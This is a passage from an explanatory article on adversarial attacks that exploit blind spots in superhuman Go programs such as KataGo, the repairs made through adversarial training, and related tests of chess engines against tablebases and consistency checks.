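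The clearest result came from layer 26. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In two or three channels of layer 26, the newest version's numbers differed from Latest's across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared Latest's activations before and after breaking a ring. They stood out less when the ring was safe for other reasons, and not at all in a control test where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.

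These channels clearly respond to rings. Their position so late in the network also fits Wu's theory, because a running total needs many layers to get round a large group. But this is weak support for double counting, since any method of judging a large group would need many layers to gather the information. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be the root cause, because the versions already differ substantially in earlier layers. They suggest targeted changes to these channels as a possible way to make KataGo more robust. Such changes would also provide much better evidence about the cause. If altering the channels corrected KataGo's judgement of rings and left its other judgements alone, the channels would be part of the cause and not just a symptom.

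### Why more games do not correct the error

Although KataGo has played an enormous number of games against itself, the positions that would expose the problem are rare. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

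A flaw that matters so seldom has almost no effect on a program's rating. As an extreme case, suppose it turns a certain win into a certain loss in one game in a thousand. Against an otherwise identical opponent without the flaw, the program would win 49.9% of its games instead of 50%. On the Elo scale, the standard rating scale for such games, the difference is

400 × log₁₀(0.501 ÷ 0.499) ≈ 0.7 points

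The true drop in strength would be smaller, because the program would have lost some of those games anyway. Detecting a difference this small would take about a million games. By contrast, the adversary's lead over KataGo at 4,096 visits was about 620 points. The flaw is the same in both cases, but the adversary tries to create a ring in every game.

The training signal is just as weak. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for KataGo's win prediction at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result. If it gave the actual result a 1% chance at every position in 0.1% of its games, those games would add only about 0.005 to the average penalty. By comparison, the penalty for a 50% prediction is 0.69. Wu argues that a correct counting method would also use more of the network's capacity. Training can therefore gain more by slightly improving the network's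 handling of something that happens in every game.

KataGo's training provides some direct evidence that rarity matters. Once a few tenths of a percent of its games started from positions with rings, its judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games.

Even the few games that contain a ring may reinforce the network's mistake, because the same network plays both sides. If it overestimates the ring's safety, the ring's owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't try to capture it. The ring can then survive to the end of the game and count as alive, which appears to confirm the mistaken evaluation. Self-play doesn't include an outside opponent who would know to capture the ring.

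### Does self-play settle on sound strategies?

Game theory offers a more general reason why self-play can leave weaknesses in place. A rock-paper-scissors program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, yet the program never improves. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this problem by learning the best reply to the average of all past play. If the program has played too much rock, it shifts towards paper, and over time its average play approaches one third of each, a mixture that no opponent can gain an advantage over.

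Wang and colleagues cite fictitious play as an idealised method that provably converges. The proof assumes an exact best reply at every step, which no one can calculate for Go. KataGo instead adjusts a network slightly using recent games, so the guarantee does not apply.

One commenter on the explainer suggested that the network may be unable to recognise rings in general but able to learn to avoid them in one corner of the board at a time. An attacker who builds rings in the top left would train it to avoid them there, and could then move to the top right. By the time the network adapted to the new corner, it would have lost what it learned about the old one, and the attacker could return to the top left and repeat the cycle.

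The adversary that beats Latest also does well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Because the weakness lasted that long, KataGo more likely never learned to judge circular groups than repeatedly learned and forgot how. Tseng and colleagues propose that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may give a program little reason to explore, so it can get stuck with a way of judging groups that works well enough against itself.

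The adversary that beats KataGo is a clear counterexample to an argument made by Czarnecki and colleagues in 2020. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, they argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Beginners' strategies may beat one another in a cycle, but among strong players, the better player should nearly always win. On that view, self-play might go wrong early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should no longer have such problems.

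The argument must still hold for perfect play, which no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's defeats show that a program can be much stronger than any human and still play far from perfectly.

### Are convolutional networks to blame?

Wu's theory suggests that the convolutional network is a plausible cause of these misjudgments, because it has to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Wu was unsure whether a different design would do better. At the time, he knew of nobody who had tried using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, for Go. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention can pass information between any two parts of the board within a single layer.

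Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program using a recipe similar to KataGo's, but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the error from a convolutional program. Training took 563 GPU-days, about 3.5% of the minimum estimate for Latest.

The resulting program was very strong, though weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation. The project's page *Vision transformer* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, with an estimated rating comparable to the strongest professionals. The researchers also commissioned three games against professionals, in which the program used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying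 Dagger opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, which the program won by 4 points.

The transformer-based Go program had the same blind spot for rings. The researchers retrained the original circular adversary against it, and the new version won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary's games tended to produce crowded boards, with small groups inside the ring. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting without a computer's help.

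The original adversary plays ordinary Go at a novice level and was not retrained against the transformer, but it still won a small share of their games, 2.5% at 512 visits. The wins suggest that both kinds of network make a similar mistake, not just that each has some weakness a determined attacker can find. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the distance across a full-sized board can't be the only difficulty.

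Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the vulnerability. Their experiment shows only that a program can have the vulnerability without a convolutional network. Convolutional networks might still make the error more likely or harder to correct. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might solve the problem. Their transformer also had far less training than KataGo, and more training might have helped.

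KataGo has since adopted transformers. In 2026, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the company's game-analysis service had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. It reported much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary play, so researchers would need to train an adversary against the new network to learn whether it also judges rings better.

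### A network that combines both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results for ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which relate distant parts of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, a mixed network won 60.8% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for an all-convolutional network and 39.9% for an all-transformer one.

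For the full-sized board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks, one entirely convolutional and the other with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They tested both on positions from 24 games between the circular adversary and KataGo. In each position, a ring was already on the board, and the network had to save it to win. Because the adversary's moves are partly random, each network played 720 games, 30 from each position. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

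The researchers also measured how well each network judged the positions before any moves were played out. The networks predicted who would own each point at the end, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. A confident prediction of the wrong owner has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, meaning undecided, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The mixed network's average was 1.07, which is much lower but still no better than predicting 0 for every point. That average may combine positions the network judged well with others it judged very badly.

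The network's design clearly matters here, because both networks trained on the same games. The mixed network was also somewhat stronger overall, which may account for part of the gap. The 720 games came from only 24 starting positions, all produced by an attack on a different program.

More importantly, Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network against an adversary trained to beat KataGo, without retraining it for the new opponent. Tseng and colleagues did retrain theirs to beat the transformer, and before that it had done poorly against the pure transformer too. So the drop from 70.44% to 23.91% shows better resistance to a known attack, but the mixed network might still lose most of its games to a new one. A fairer comparison would train a new adversary against each of the two networks with the same amount of computation.

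The experiment also provides evidence about self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause. To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained both of their full-board networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play, yet the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. Self-play therefore can't be necessary for the error. Human and self-play games are alike in that large, vulnerable rings almost never occur in either.

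### How much of Wu's theory survives

The best-supported part of the theory is that the ring itself matters, because breaking it while leaving almost everything else unchanged usually corrects the network's judgement. The problem needs a looser definition to cover nearly complete rings and other large groups, but those cases do not explain away the results from these matched positions.

Convolution has become a less important part of the explanation. A network that passed information only between neighbours would need 20 layers to send a total once round a 20-stone ring, so the vision transformer, which has only 16, must use some other method if it counts liberties more than once. Attention connects distant points directly, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and it could learn an unreliable shortcut for that too. ResTNet's results suggest that a network's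 design can make the error less frequent, though no design tested so far has removed it.

Double counting remains a plausible guess about the detailed mechanism. It explains why KataGo overestimates its rings and detects the danger so late, but no experiment described here has found a running total inside the network. The theory makes testable predictions. In its simplest version, a count goes around a short ring more times than a long one in the same number of layers. If two rings have the same number of liberties, the network should therefore overestimate the shorter one by more, though this may not hold for rings small enough for a few layers to cover at once.

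Later experiments most strengthen the part of the explanation that concerns the shortage of examples. It applies to both convolutional networks and transformers, whether they train on human games or self-play. Self-play adds another difficulty, because a program is unlikely to discover a mistake that its opponent shares.

Wu told Go Magic that people can often grasp the idea of a circular group from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of many variations. The two sides may have different numbers of liberties, some shared and some not. Their eyes may differ in size, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Each of these features multiplies the number of cases. If Wu is right, adding positions with circular groups to the training data should correct most of KataGo's errors but leave it vulnerable to unusual combinations of these features.

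## Has further training closed the holes in Go programs?

The passing trick was the easiest of KataGo's known weaknesses to repair. A hard-coded rule against passing too early was enough for KataGo to beat the passing adversary in every game.

The rule works because the flaw involves only one kind of move, and a simple algorithm can decide when that move is safe. But the flaw remains, because the rule does not change the network. Tseng and colleagues still switch the rule on when they train an adversary against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, since the adversary might otherwise rediscover the trick. There is no equally simple rule for rings. Whether an opponent can capture a ring depends on liberties, eyes and the neighbouring groups, so the network has to learn to judge it.

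### Adding rings to the training games

Since December 2022, KataGo's training run has started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the circular attack is already under way. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks against itself so that it learns to withstand them. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share was 0.08% at first, and the positions were handwritten, based on the original adversary's strategy. Online players then found other arrangements of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

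KataGo soon learned to defeat the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that a May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without using search. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

However, the original adversary had not changed since the repair. When the researchers resumed its training against the May 2023 network, it recovered, winning 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

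By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much adversarial training as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues attacked it with an adversary they had trained for several months, regularly updating the adversary's opponent to KataGo's newest network. This adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary had to specialise because KataGo's training had left fewer openings.

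In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a faster decline than the original adversary's. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It built larger, oblong rings and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

The table shows how the adversary trained against each network performed.

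| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latest (June 2022), no adversarial training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each row pairs a different adversary with a different network, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits does not mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. The adversary with the oblong rings also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The December network therefore already had this weakness, but the earlier attack did not exploit it.

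The newer attack also took less computation to train. Both adversaries started from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. From there, the December attack took 1,098 GPU-days of training and the May 2024 attack took 293. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the December adversary's slow curriculum and to the shape it happened to settle on, which was hard to improve. Including the training it inherited, the newer adversary took about 9% as much computation to train as the network it beat.

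The earlier formula, 2p − 1, turns the 56% win rate into a lower bound of 0.12 on the May 2024 network's exploitability. A 27% win rate gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never below zero. But a 27% win rate is still good evidence of a blind spot if the attacker loses most of the board whenever its trap fails. In the sample games at 65,536 visits on *Positional adversarial training*, the December attack's losing margins ranged from 183.5 to 281.5 points.

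Pelrine learned to carry out both attacks without a computer's help. The December attack was much harder to copy, and he failed more than 20 times against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He finally won by disguising his last threat against the ring as an ordinary, valuable move. The move threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring and filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the string, then played elsewhere when it still had one chance to save the ring. The other attack, which used larger rings, worked on his third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits.

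### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not use rings. They started training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings, hoping it would find a different attack. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

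The attack relies on the superko rule against repeating a whole-board position. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone in a tight space beside one of the adversary's dead groups. It adds a second stone next to it, for no good reason.
2. The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that stone. But doing so would put a single KataGo stone back where it started and leave the rest of the board unchanged, so the superko rule forbids it.
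4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next move to make a second eye. Its dead group is now alive.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offered its opponent two stones at move 206, which was still harmless then. It kept repeating the offer, and at move 344 the sacrifice revived a large opposing group at the top of the board. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

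The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not help KataGo even without that rule.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He points out that the form of the rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes are reasonably common in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order, so superko doesn't apply and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and applies that lesson too widely. He found that older KataGo networks misjudged the positions too.

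A fairly short search can correct this error because the disaster is only two or three moves away. Correcting the misjudgement of rings takes much more search, because in the circular attack the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, and the attacker can lengthen that delay.

The gift attack also requires KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not to search it thoroughly enough to find the reply. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of them, and if there are none, it will spend more of its search on the gift and find the reply. This balance gets harder to achieve as visits increase, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at a single visit per move, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

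Wu also added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Nobody appears to have reported training a new gift adversary against that network, so this result shows only that KataGo can resist the known version.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers repaired each weakness after someone reported it. Tseng and colleagues tested whether many such repairs in advance could make a program robust. They began with Latest and the original circular adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until its win rate against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new victim.

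Iterated adversarial training did not need handwritten positions, because the victim played whole games against the adversary. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training games, a far larger share than in KataGo's own run. The rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength.

Each victim soon learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though its win rate rarely reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, the victims also usually beat the adversaries from all previous rounds, probably because their training data still included games from those rounds. So they showed no sign of the cycle that a commenter on the original attack had suggested, in which a program forgets how to handle rings in one corner while learning about another.

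The adversaries kept finding new versions of the circular attack, with either a large or a small group inside the ring. In rounds four to six, the adversary first claimed an area for itself and let the victim invade it, which cut off the group that would end up inside the ring. The ninth adversary came to use a small diamond of stones most often. Pelrine and his colleagues judge that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the victims had to learn each new version separately.

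The final victim was tested against the ninth adversary, which it had not faced in training. The adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had trained only against victims using up to 512.

This adversary had developed alongside the victims, so Tseng and colleagues also trained one that had never played the earlier victims. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary and found another ring attack, in which it leads the victim to build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The connection is normally secure because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play at the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. The victim connects it, but this uses up the ring's last liberty,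 and the adversary captures the ring. The victim could have captured one of the many loose stones nearby instead.

This adversary won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another new adversary, which starts the game by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits, but they also won most of their games when they searched less than the victim. Using only 64 visits against victims using 512, these two and the gift adversary each won between 55% and 91% of their games against their own victims.

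The steep drop at 4,096 visits is encouraging but doesn't prove that the final victim is safe there. The ninth adversary did well at much higher visit counts. Training is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep searches. The researchers could not tell whether the first new adversary had reached its limit or would have improved in the same way with more training.

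Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that iterated training takes a lot because it requires finding enough different attacks to learn from.

They also report that the adversary that won 81% of its games took about 5% as much compute as the final victim, and that the ninth adversary, including all its predecessors, took 26% as much. These percentages understate the compute needed for attack relative to defence, because most of the victim's total is the 21,681 GPU-days that they estimate Latest's ordinary training took. The defence, including the adversaries it required, added only about 6,600 GPU-days. The first attack took about 21% as much compute as the defence, and the ninth adversary took slightly more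 than the defence. However, an attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only 1,005 GPU-days to produce the ninth.

### What the repairs achieved

The repaired programs beat the attacks they trained on, so an attacker now needs a new one. The new attacks also tend to be weaker. The original adversary won 72% of its games against Latest at 10 million visits, while the best attack on the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits.

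The victims in the iterated experiment also learned to resist some attacks they had not trained against. Over the first four rounds, they got steadily better at resisting the adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. They then stopped improving, but the final victim lost only 5% of its games against that adversary. The experiment's ninth adversary, by contrast, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The two kinds of adversarial training therefore seem to have left some of the same gaps.

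The repairs did little harm to ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim of the nine rounds was about 107 rating points weaker than Latest and lost 66% of their games, but it was still clearly superhuman. KataGo's main networks kept getting stronger while they trained on rings.

None of these programs is human-robust, because they lose to attacks that, according to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against virtually every time. A player can stop most of the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and can stop the gift attack by not offering the gift.

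More thinking time is only a partial remedy. Tseng and colleagues found that a program needed more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose visits stayed fixed. Since the copy is a far better Go player than the adversaries, extra search is an inefficient way to correct the program's errors about rings.

These results fit Wu's view that a network needs examples of many variations to learn what a person can grasp from a few. He told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. An adversary can win by finding just one kind of ring that the network still gets wrong.

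Training on known blind spots can also create new ones. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network for the smaller 9-by-9 board, trained partly on blind spots that people had identified by hand. In some tests it was as much as 200 rating points stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. According to the release notes, it probably plays a small share of variations worse because it has different blind spots, and it has become worse at judging positions on the full-sized board. The decline on the full-sized board comes from months of training on one board size, so it doesn't show that adding positions with rings to KataGo's normal training does similar damage.

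### Defences still to try

Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. Finding that many attacks would require a method that uses much less computation. One possibility is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker alters the numbers inside the network instead of searching for moves that cause the same failure. This is faster, but some of the altered states may not correspond to any position that can arise in a game.

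A program could also train against a population of players. In a method called PSRO, which resembles fictitious play, each new player learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones and then joins the population. The population might include a player that attacks rings, which ordinary self-play almost never produces. But each new player still has to find the weakness, and in the Go experiments that step took the most computation.

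DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, aims directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go need not rule out this approach. But DeepNash can only approximate such a strategy in a game that large, and its approximation may still have rare blind spots.

In all these experiments, the victim did not learn while an adversary was training against it. A program that kept learning during play might adapt before an adversary had perfected its attack. This would help most if the attacker could reach the program only by playing against it. But KataGo is free to download, so an attacker can train against a private copy. Pelrine's wins show that a person can then use the attack without further help from a computer.

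Changing the network's design is another option. However, a retrained ring attack beat the vision transformer, and researchers have tested the more promising ResTNet hybrid only against an existing adversary.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. According to *About This Run*, the update page for its public training run, the first official release to support transformer networks came out on July 29, 2026. By August 25, the run had received its first transformers, and the developers planned to use them for self-play soon. By September 15, training was going quickly and well, although the developers suspected that problems in the training process were keeping the new networks from reaching their full strength. The run's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer.

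Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on circular groups or against a newly trained adversary, so their robustness is unmeasured. Their high ratings don't measure it either, because they come from games against other KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of these opponents has to be good at exploiting circular groups. The earlier vision transformer is a reason for caution, although it had far less training than KataGo's new networks and its self-play did not include KataGo's collection of circular-group positions.

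Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost all three games of his 2017 match against AlphaGo, discussed the weakness on a livestream in August 2026. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site Phoenix, Ke said that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to be stupid. They play messy, apparently senseless moves, and the program follows along until it is slowly worn down. He said this works even when the person gives the program nine stones. He described it as exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it in 2017.

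Ke's account matches Pelrine's method and nine-stone win, but Ke doesn't say which programs or versions he had in mind, so it is unclear from his post whether the method works against KataGo's new networks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, because several programs of similar design misjudge rings, but it is hard to check. Random moves fail against even a little search, so a successful attacker's moves may look senseless, but they build a particular kind of trap.

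Shin Jin-seo's match a month earlier shows how hard it is to beat KataGo in the usual way. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) quotes him as saying KataGo's third move in the first game was completely unexpected and ruined his preparation. He was so shaken that he wanted to ask for a restart, even though he had a two-stone handicap.

Testing the new networks properly would mean training an adversary against them. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo had just begun to release, because they would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their modified copy first. Researchers would probably face similar work with the transformers. If the training then needed about as much compute as the attack on the May 2024 network, it would take roughly 300 GPU-days, starting from an existing adversary.

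## Do superhuman game programs fail when nobody is attacking them?

The circular and gift attacks both need an opponent who steers the game towards a weakness. An error that a program makes without such an opponent can't be the result of an attacker's optimisation. Large rings occasionally arise in human games, but too rarely to show how often programs misjudge them there. Researchers have therefore looked for other positions where they can prove a program wrong.

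An error of this kind is a sign of uneven ability only when people find the position easy. In harder positions, a superhuman program can fall short of perfect play and still do better than any person would.

### Chess endings with known answers

A group at the University of Alberta (2024) asked whether anyone can beat the strongest programs "fairly", without tricks, and how close those programs come to perfect play. Nobody knows what perfect play is for most of a game, so the comparison is possible only in late endgames. In chess, databases called tablebases give the correct result and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces.

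In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. They ran it on every distinct legal position in nine endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings, except those where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the results for a strong network in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and one other piece.

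| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, Leela made a mistake in about one position in 430 without search and one in 29,000 with 400 visits. With search, it made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. Training also made a large difference. An early network, after 60 training updates, made a mistake in about one four-piece position in 120 with the same amount of search.

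Haque and colleagues grouped positions roughly by how far away checkmate was, and found that the network had higher error rates in the groups with fewer positions. This resembles the explanation of KataGo's trouble with rings, although they counted positions in the tablebase rather than in Leela's training games.

Search occasionally made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but a search of up to 1,600 visits switched to a king move that only draws. The value output overrated the position after the king move, and a small search could not reveal this. With 2,700 or more visits, Leela played the pawn move. Deeper search eventually corrected every error of this type that Haque and colleagues analysed.

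The researchers did not test people, but a person would be very unlikely to match Leela's rate of one mistake in 29,000. The errors therefore show that Leela is imperfect, but they don't show that it is worse than people at anything.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found an error that looks more like a blind spot. They compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading chess engine that examines far more positions than Leela but evaluates each one with a much smaller network. In one ending, White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn. Without search, Stockfish threw away the win in 2,388 of 931,942 positions, and in 87% of those White was attacking the pawn. They note that human players usually don't miss the chance to capture it. But they tested both engines at reduced strength and did not repeat this ending with search. In the four endings where they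 added a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

### KataGo against perfect play

Go has no tablebases, but an exact solver can solve some endgames. Near the end of a game, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that no longer affect one another. The solver works out the value of each area separately and combines the results, so it can find perfect play in endgames more than 60 moves long.

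Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. Their hardest test was a set of 22 problems from a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a small mistake loses the game. Berlekamp and Wolfe designed the problems to be difficult, but they can't have tailored them to KataGo's weaknesses because KataGo didn't exist until long afterward.

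A strong KataGo network chose a correct move in 58.2% of these problems without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. On 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, many of which had several winning moves, it scored 94.3% without search and 98.3% with 100 visits. But small error rates add up over a game. When KataGo played out these endgames against the solver from winning positions, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of them.

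More search did not reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. A weak network improved steadily on the hard problems, though only to about 60%. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one problem, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a longer search. It gave both winning and losing moves high chances of success, so it could not tell them apart. In another problem, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, almost all of its search was going into a single losing move.

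Husna and Müller found that many of the mistakes involved long corridors, narrow strips of unclaimed points whose values differ only slightly. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Such errors rarely matter in ordinary games, where the margin is seldom exactly half a point. The study has no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether these problems are easier for people than for KataGo. It mainly shows that a strong program can keep making mistakes in quiet positions even with a thousand times more search.

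### Positions that must be worth the same

Outside the endgame, nobody can look up the correct evaluation of a chess position, but a program's evaluations can still be checked against each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave Leela pairs of positions that should receive the same evaluation. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is badly wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

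They used four checks. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling should not change Leela's evaluation, and neither should swapping the two sides' pieces. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. It should also stay the same after the move Leela recommends, since a best move should not worsen its player's prospects.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A difference of 0.5 is large, equal to the gap between an even game and one in which a player expects to score 75%. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when Leela used 400 visits.

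| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rotated boards came from randomly generated positions with few pieces, unlike most positions in Leela's games. The other three checks used middlegame positions from master-level games, so the failures they found are better evidence about ordinary play. In one of those positions, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

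These contradictions are the clearest evidence so far of uneven ability when nobody is attacking. A novice knows that turning a pawnless board around doesn't change who is winning. But large contradictions are rare, and rarer with more search. For recommended moves, the share of differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with a single visit to 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. At 1,600 visits and above, Fluri and colleagues found no differences greater than 0.75 for this check.

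The researchers also searched for failures with an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions and kept those that produced the largest contradictions. With 1,600 visits, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of cases when rotated boards were sampled at random and in 0.2% to 0.5% when the algorithm searched for them. The same kind of error therefore occurred without an attacker, though the algorithm found it four to ten times as often.

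Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. It produced large contradictions more often than Leela, partly because it is quicker to rate a position as completely won or lost. Later work suggests that these failures come from shallow search. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Méndez and colleagues had found similar contradictions in Stockfish when it searched ten half-moves ahead. Martin and colleagues reproduced them, then found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. They report that the contradictions in each position disappeared beyond a certain depth.

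### Ladders

Ladders are an older weakness of Go programs. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it, and the first player threatens again, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The escaping player loses the whole chain at the edge of the board unless it reaches a friendly stone first. Beginners learn to follow the diagonal by eye before starting the chase.

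According to Wu, the hard part for a network is recognising that a stone far away across empty space could matter. Unlike the trouble with rings, this weakness has little to do with counting liberties, because the groups involved are small. Search can solve a ladder by playing it out, but the solution doesn't carry over from one variation to the next, so it may have to solve the same ladder again in dozens or hundreds of variations. A person reads the ladder once and reconsiders only when a move changes the result.

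Wu addressed this by having an ordinary algorithm work out the ladders and feeding the results to KataGo's network as extra inputs. As far as he could tell, the program then stopped making mistakes in common ladders. But it played worse in some very rare positions where a player should start a ladder that doesn't work, because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. When the inputs mark a ladder as failing, the program searches it less. Wu accepted this because normal ladders are easily 100 times as common.

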